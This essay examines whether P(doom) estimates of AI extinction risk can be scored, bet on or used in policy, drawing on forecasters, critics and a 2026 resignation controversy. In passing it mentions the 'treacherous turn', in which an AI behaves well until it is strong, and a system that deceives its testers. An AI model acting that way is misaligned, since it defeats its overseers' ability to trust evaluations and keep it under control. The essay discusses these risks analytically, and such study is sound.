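Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of an 80% chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. P(doom) estimates can't build up a record of scores as rain forecasts do, because extinction can happen only once and would leave nobody to calculate the score.

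### What survival would prove

Suppose one person puts extinction within ten years at 10% and another puts it at 0.01%. If people are still around in 2036, the 10% forecast will score 0.01 and the lower one almost zero. But the lower forecast wins in every world where anyone can compare the two, including a world that was merely lucky. Survival is weak evidence between them, with a Bayes factor of only:

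0.9999 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.11

An onlooker who had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should now favour the optimist by 53% to 47%. A forecast of near certainty is much easier to refute. If one person had said 10% and another 99.9%, the absence of a catastrophe would favour the first by a Bayes factor of 900.

A warning can also change what happens. The economics columnist Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells the story of an astrologer who had correctly predicted a death at the court of Louis XI. The king planned to execute him, but first asked the astrologer to predict his own death. The astrologer saved his life by answering that he would die three days before the king. Likewise, if a high P(doom) frightens governments into taking precautions that work, humanity's survival will not show that the figure was too high.

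Forecasts are easier to check when their deadlines are short and people would survive the events they describe. In September 2026 Paul Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Inc. Russia. His figure in November, perhaps 20% within a year, covered a wider range of harms, many of which would leave survivors. A year without any of these harms would favour a forecast of 1% over his 20% by a factor of only 1.24 (0.99 ÷ 0.80). If both forecasters repeated their figures every year for ten such years, the factor would grow to about 8.

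### Records on other questions

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, so an obvious substitute is to trust people who have forecast well on questions that have since been resolved. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did win gold, which gives their forecast a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. A forecast of 20% would have scored 0.64, and the result would have favored it over theirs by a Bayes factor of nearly 9.

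That is a reason to distrust their view of how fast AI improves, though not necessarily their view of extinction. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that forecasting skill carries over at all. They argue that an excellent record on elections would not make a forecaster believable if she announced, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year (*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, 2024).

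In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that people's track records on AI questions should carry some weight, since someone who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress is a poor guide to whether the danger is hype. This is fair, but track records mostly help in judging the early steps of the argument for doom, because a person could predict every benchmark correctly without knowing whether a superintelligence would obey anyone.

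Narayanan and Kapoor add that scoring forecasts can fail to reveal exaggerated estimates of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%, so he exaggerates a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. If the questions' true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts to detect his error reliably with the Brier score. It would still take about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

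Those numbers are enormous because very few questions in the mixture concern rare events. A test made up only of one-in-a-million events would reveal his error with far fewer questions. Over 500 such questions, he would expect about five events to happen, and if his 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be below 1%. Such a test could show that someone exaggerates rare dangers in general, but not that extinction from AI is a rare danger.

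People will be able to check forecasts of smaller AI disasters, and the results might provide better evidence about larger ones. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast how likely AI is to cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

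Astronomers reason this way about asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones because the same physics applies to both. For AI, the method should work best for catastrophes that would be larger versions of familiar crimes, such as cyberattacks. It would work badly for the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong, because there would be no small disasters to count.

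### Markets and bets

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell a contract that pays £1 if an event happens, so a price of 30p suggests a probability of about 30%. A contract on human extinction could never pay out, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. Even someone with a P(doom) of 90% has no reason to buy it, except to sell it to someone else.

A contract that pays if humanity survives doesn't solve the problem either. A promise of £1 in 2050 if humanity survives is worth the same as an equally safe ordinary bond that pays £1 in 2050, since the bond is also worthless if everyone is dead. Both prices depend mainly on interest rates. Widespread fear of doom might raise those rates, because people who expect no future have less reason to save, but a belief that AI is about to make everyone rich would raise them too.

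Prediction markets can cover disasters that leave survivors, and milestones on the way to powerful AI, but traders have to agree on what counts, which can be difficult. On Metaculus, a forecasting site that doesn't use money, more than 1,300 people gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

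Private bets run into the same difficulty over payment. The usual repair is the arrangement Shapira described to Destiny, in which the pessimist takes money now and repays more later if the world survives. The largest repayment he should accept is:

repayment = loan with normal interest ÷ (1 − P(doom))

Suppose a pessimist with a P(doom) of 50% borrows £1,000 for ten years from an optimist with a P(doom) of 1%, when the normal interest rate is 5%. Without any risk of doom, the pessimist would owe £1,629. Given their estimates, the pessimist should agree to repay anything up to £3,258, and the optimist should lend for a repayment of at least £1,645. Any repayment between £1,645 and £3,258 looks like a good deal to both of them.

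In practice the bet is an unsecured loan, so the optimist also has to consider whether the borrower can repay it. Someone who expects the world to end may well have spent the money. If a bank charges the borrower 7% to cover that risk, he would owe £1,967, which looks like a P(doom) of 17% even if the bank never considered catastrophe. He would also be foolish to accept the optimist's terms and owe £3,000 when he could borrow from the bank for much less.

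A P(doom) of 5% would raise the fair repayment on these bets from £1,629 to £1,715, but half a percentage point of extra interest would raise it by almost the same amount. The bets can show that someone with a very high figure is sincere, but they can't be used to distinguish 1% from 5%.

### The case against using P(doom) in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these estimates. Insurers justify their probabilities with past cases. John Graunt, a London merchant, did the same in 1662, when he used parish records to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before age six. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* points out that anyone could repeat his sums, and contrasts them with P(doom).

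AI has never caused an extinction, so forecasters have to base their estimates on something similar, and their choice largely determines the result. A commenter on *AI might kill everyone*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, starts from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. That implies a 1 in 100,000 risk of extinction per decade, and the commenter's own guess is lower, at about 1 in 10 million. Someone who starts from the extinctions of large animals after humans arrived will get a far higher number.

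There is also no theory of AI as reliable as the physics used to predict asteroid impacts, so the estimates rest on the forecaster's judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They accept that a forecaster need not explain her odds on a horse race, since people can ignore them, but argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could reasonably accept. If it banned the open release of AI models, for instance, it would burden particular companies and users to prevent a danger that many well-informed people doubt.

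Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published figures are too high, partly because people who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and partly because a high P(doom) has become a way to show commitment to the cause. The way forecasts are scored may also push figures up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty, so Narayanan and Kapoor think an uncertain forecaster does best to report the higher end of her range.

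This last complaint is weaker than the others. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 5%. That is about fifty times the lower figure, but it is also the number she needs to make a decision, so reporting it does not exaggerate the risk.

When they reposted the essay in 2026 on their site, AI as Normal Technology, they added that they were not accusing forecasters of trying to mislead. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and values its work. They mainly wanted policymakers to know that a P(doom), unlike most forecasts policymakers see, doesn't come from a validated model.

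Shapira had answered the original essay within about a week, accusing Kapoor of "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology" (Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024)). The charge misses most of the argument, because Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object that nobody has good enough evidence to justify the p(doom) estimates.

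A better reply is that the same uncertainty applies to the skeptics' own claims about risk. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk, and Hickman asked how much it would increase. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a respectable political principle, but it doesn't make a low estimate more accurate than a high one.

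Another reader, Malcolm Sharpe, argued that even reliable figures would not show how much a policy would change the risk, which is what a government needs to know (AI Snake Oil). If astronomers were sure that people would deflect any dangerous asteroid, they could put the risk near zero, but it would be a mistake to cancel the deflection programme for that reason. The risk if nobody acts is easy to work out for asteroids but much harder for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable in order to sell them, so a world with rapid progress and no work on safety is hardly realistic.

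### Whether to drop the term

Isaac King wants to reduce the danger from AI and thinks talking about P(doom) makes this harder. In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, he argues that the term is ambiguous and that listeners have to accept two strange ideas at once, that AI might kill everyone and that such a claim can have a percentage attached. People who dislike the claim can dismiss the percentage as made up and stop listening. Campaigners persuaded the world to worry about nuclear war and climate change without putting explicit probabilities at the centre of public debate.

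King also thinks people now use the term to signal group membership. Some announce a high figure to show they belong, and their opponents can dismiss the whole group as "doomers" when one member argues badly. He would use ordinary language with a general audience, such as "We're gambling with our lives on an unproven technology," and would say exactly which event he means when talking to people who understand probability.

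One reader replied that describing the risk in ordinary language invites the answer that every technology is risky and people are still here, and that it is hard to explain why AI differs without saying how large the risk is. King accepted this but preferred to let the other side bring up probability. The same reader thought that believing AI might kill everyone marks a person out far more than any term for it does.

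### Decisions that need only a rough figure

Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that people who give such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling", and he continues to give them. Doing so can still be reasonable, because doing nothing about a danger is also a decision, and it makes sense only if the risk is low enough. Cyprus Mail's *Not AI doom* (2026) reassures readers that the risk of extinction is "probably vanishingly small", which is also an estimate, though it contains no number.

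A researcher who studies risk analysis, writing on the blog of the AI critic Gary Marcus, recommends first working out which P(doom) would change a decision. People care about the figure because the higher it is, the more they are willing to give up to reduce the danger. Suppose a safety rule would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, and is worth adopting if it lowers that risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Anyone with a P(doom) above 1% should support it. One of Hanania's readers similarly argues that 2% and 17% call for much the same policies.

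This works less well for drastic measures. If a ban would remove four-fifths of the risk but is justified only if it cuts the risk by at least 16 percentage points, then the risk must be at least 20% to justify it, and many researchers give ranges that extend both below and above 20%. In September 2026 California's governor signed bills that set up independent checks on AI models and a register of AI auditors, according to the Los Angeles Times. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could support those bills as easily as someone who puts it at 50%. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator sets safety rules is much harder to support at 1%.

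Narayanan and Kapoor also favour policies that suit a wide range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. The reader who said that uncertainty cuts both ways wanted those policies to also help if the risk is high. A register of auditors would clearly help even if the risk were negligible, but someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 50% would think it far too little.

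A rough figure can also rule out extreme confidence. If a person says 10% and her odds could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, her range runs from about 1% to 53%. That range is too wide for choosing between many policies, but it excludes 0.01% and 99.9%. This reasoning depends on 10% being a sensible starting point, which a confident sceptic would dispute.

Numbers also let people catch one another's mistakes. In one of Hickman's examples, a person puts doom at one in a million, but would raise this to one in a thousand if AI helped hackers to shut down the US power grid for a day. He gives such an attack a 1% chance. The futures with an attack then contribute:

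0.01 × 0.001 = 1 in 100,000

This is ten times his original total, so his numbers are inconsistent. Hickman made this mistake himself, but it supports her case, because nobody could have found it if he had only said "very unlikely".

Even an accurate number can leave out what a decision-maker most needs to know. Harford mentions a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to whether people would want it in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government that somehow knew P(doom) was exactly 10% would still not know whether to guard against a stolen model, an engineered virus or a system that deceives its testers.

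### September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and several months at Anthropic, started that month's alarm when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", almost the wording King had recommended, and gave no percentage. Cyprus Mail reported that he got ten friends to repost his message, and Axios reported that it drew more than 110 million views on X.

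The number came from Evan Hubinger, who wrote in a post backing Coxon that the probability of extinction within a decade was above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned (TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*). The presenter replied "Wow. Oh my god" when Hinton called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable" on BBC television the next day.

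The science writer Philip Ball observes in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that none of this was new. Researchers had published similar or higher figures for years. Axios said Hubinger's support had made Coxon's warning "vastly more explosive", which counts against King's view that percentages are poor rhetoric. But critics also focused their attacks on the percentage, as King would have expected.

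Reports soon repeated the figure without its original details. Some changed the deadline to 2030, and by December *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, a L'Express article on whether such numbers are credible, attributed the 10% to Coxon.

Many people thought the warnings were marketing. Anthropic was weeks away from going public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion, and saying that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, said that doomsday scenarios help AI companies recruit a certain kind of person (Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end*). Others suspected that the leading companies wanted regulation that would keep out new competitors.

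Coxon had denied in his post that it was a marketing stunt. *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy* (Winnerman, 2026) reports that he had also given up stock options shortly before the expected share sale, which is better evidence of sincerity than a denial. Hubinger still worked for Anthropic and had more to gain from its success, but telling investors that the company has no plan to control its future product is unlikely to help sell shares.

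A company can still profit from its employees' honest fears. Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress across the industry, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed. A slowdown might protect the companies already in front, which could be a reason to suspect self-interest. Their motives could explain why they gave the warning, but have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

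### Deep uncertainty or a safety alarm

Axios writes that inside an AI company, Hubinger's 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. To outsiders, Axios says, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe.

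The software engineer Jake Gold thinks that when Anthropic's head of alignment science says 10%, people outside the industry are bound to take it as an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events (Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*). An aircraft engineer's 10%, by contrast, would rest on tests of parts and records of crashes. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* adds that most AI researchers who expect doom know very little about the fields they expect it to come from, such as biology.

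But regulators would not let the aircraft fly merely because the engineer's figure was a guess. The manufacturer has to show that it is safe, so "we don't know" is enough to keep it on the ground. Much of the dispute over the number is therefore about who should carry the burden of proof. If AI companies carried it, it would hardly matter how people understood the 10%, since deep uncertainty would be a reason to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor believe instead that critics have to prove the danger before a government may act, and a guess does not meet that standard.

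Waiting for proof has its own risk. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) repeats his estimate of about 50% and warns that the answers may arrive too late. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the same possibility at the start of their essay. The aircraft comparison also leaves out competition. Grounding one company's aircraft protects its passengers, but stopping one AI company protects few people if its rivals continue.

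### Shendruk and Gowers

In *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), the journalist Amanda Shendruk rejects P(doom) altogether, calling it "a hunch with a percent sign." She says a famous researcher's figure rests on his reputation instead of data. She argues that averaging many such hunches only turns many baseless numbers into one, and quotes Grace and colleagues' own warning that AI experts have not proved to be accurate forecasters.

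Her criticism applies equally to low estimates. If 10% is baseless because nobody has any data, so is 0.01%, and readers who reject both can't conclude that the risk is low. She also points out that religious predictions of the end of the world have always been wrong, an argument that Robins used in 2025 and dropped a year later.

Shendruk also argues that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI already does. The AI Incident Database has recorded more than 1,600 cases, including a self-driving car that hit a child and a scam that used fake videos of Canada's prime minister to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. The records, which she admits are incomplete, show that the harms are real, but not that people would give them more attention if researchers stopped discussing extinction.

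The mathematician Timothy Gowers had ignored the subject for a different reason, which was that he feared what he would have to do if the arguments convinced him. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his young grandson in the face without trying to prevent it. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), published on 16 October, explains why he finally began to read about it.

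The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, asked Gowers to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. Gowers agreed because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and wanted more people to think about it. He writes that he is far too uncertain to argue for any position.

He sorts arguments into layers, starting with the objections people think of when they first hear about the danger, then the standard replies, then the answers to those replies. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky that was never released. His main argument then was that AI would need wants of its own before it could want to kill anyone, which he now puts in the bottom layer. He hopes that people who dismiss the danger for such reasons will at least learn the replies, a more modest aim than persuading them to adopt a number.

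Gowers does use a number to justify the work, calculating that mathematicians would save more than eight million lives on average if they could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The calculation depends on how much the work would reduce P(doom), not on P(doom) itself, but the reduction is no easier to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a large enough prize justifies almost any sacrifice, however unlikely the prize is. By Gowers's calculation, cutting the risk by only one in a billion would save about eight lives on average.
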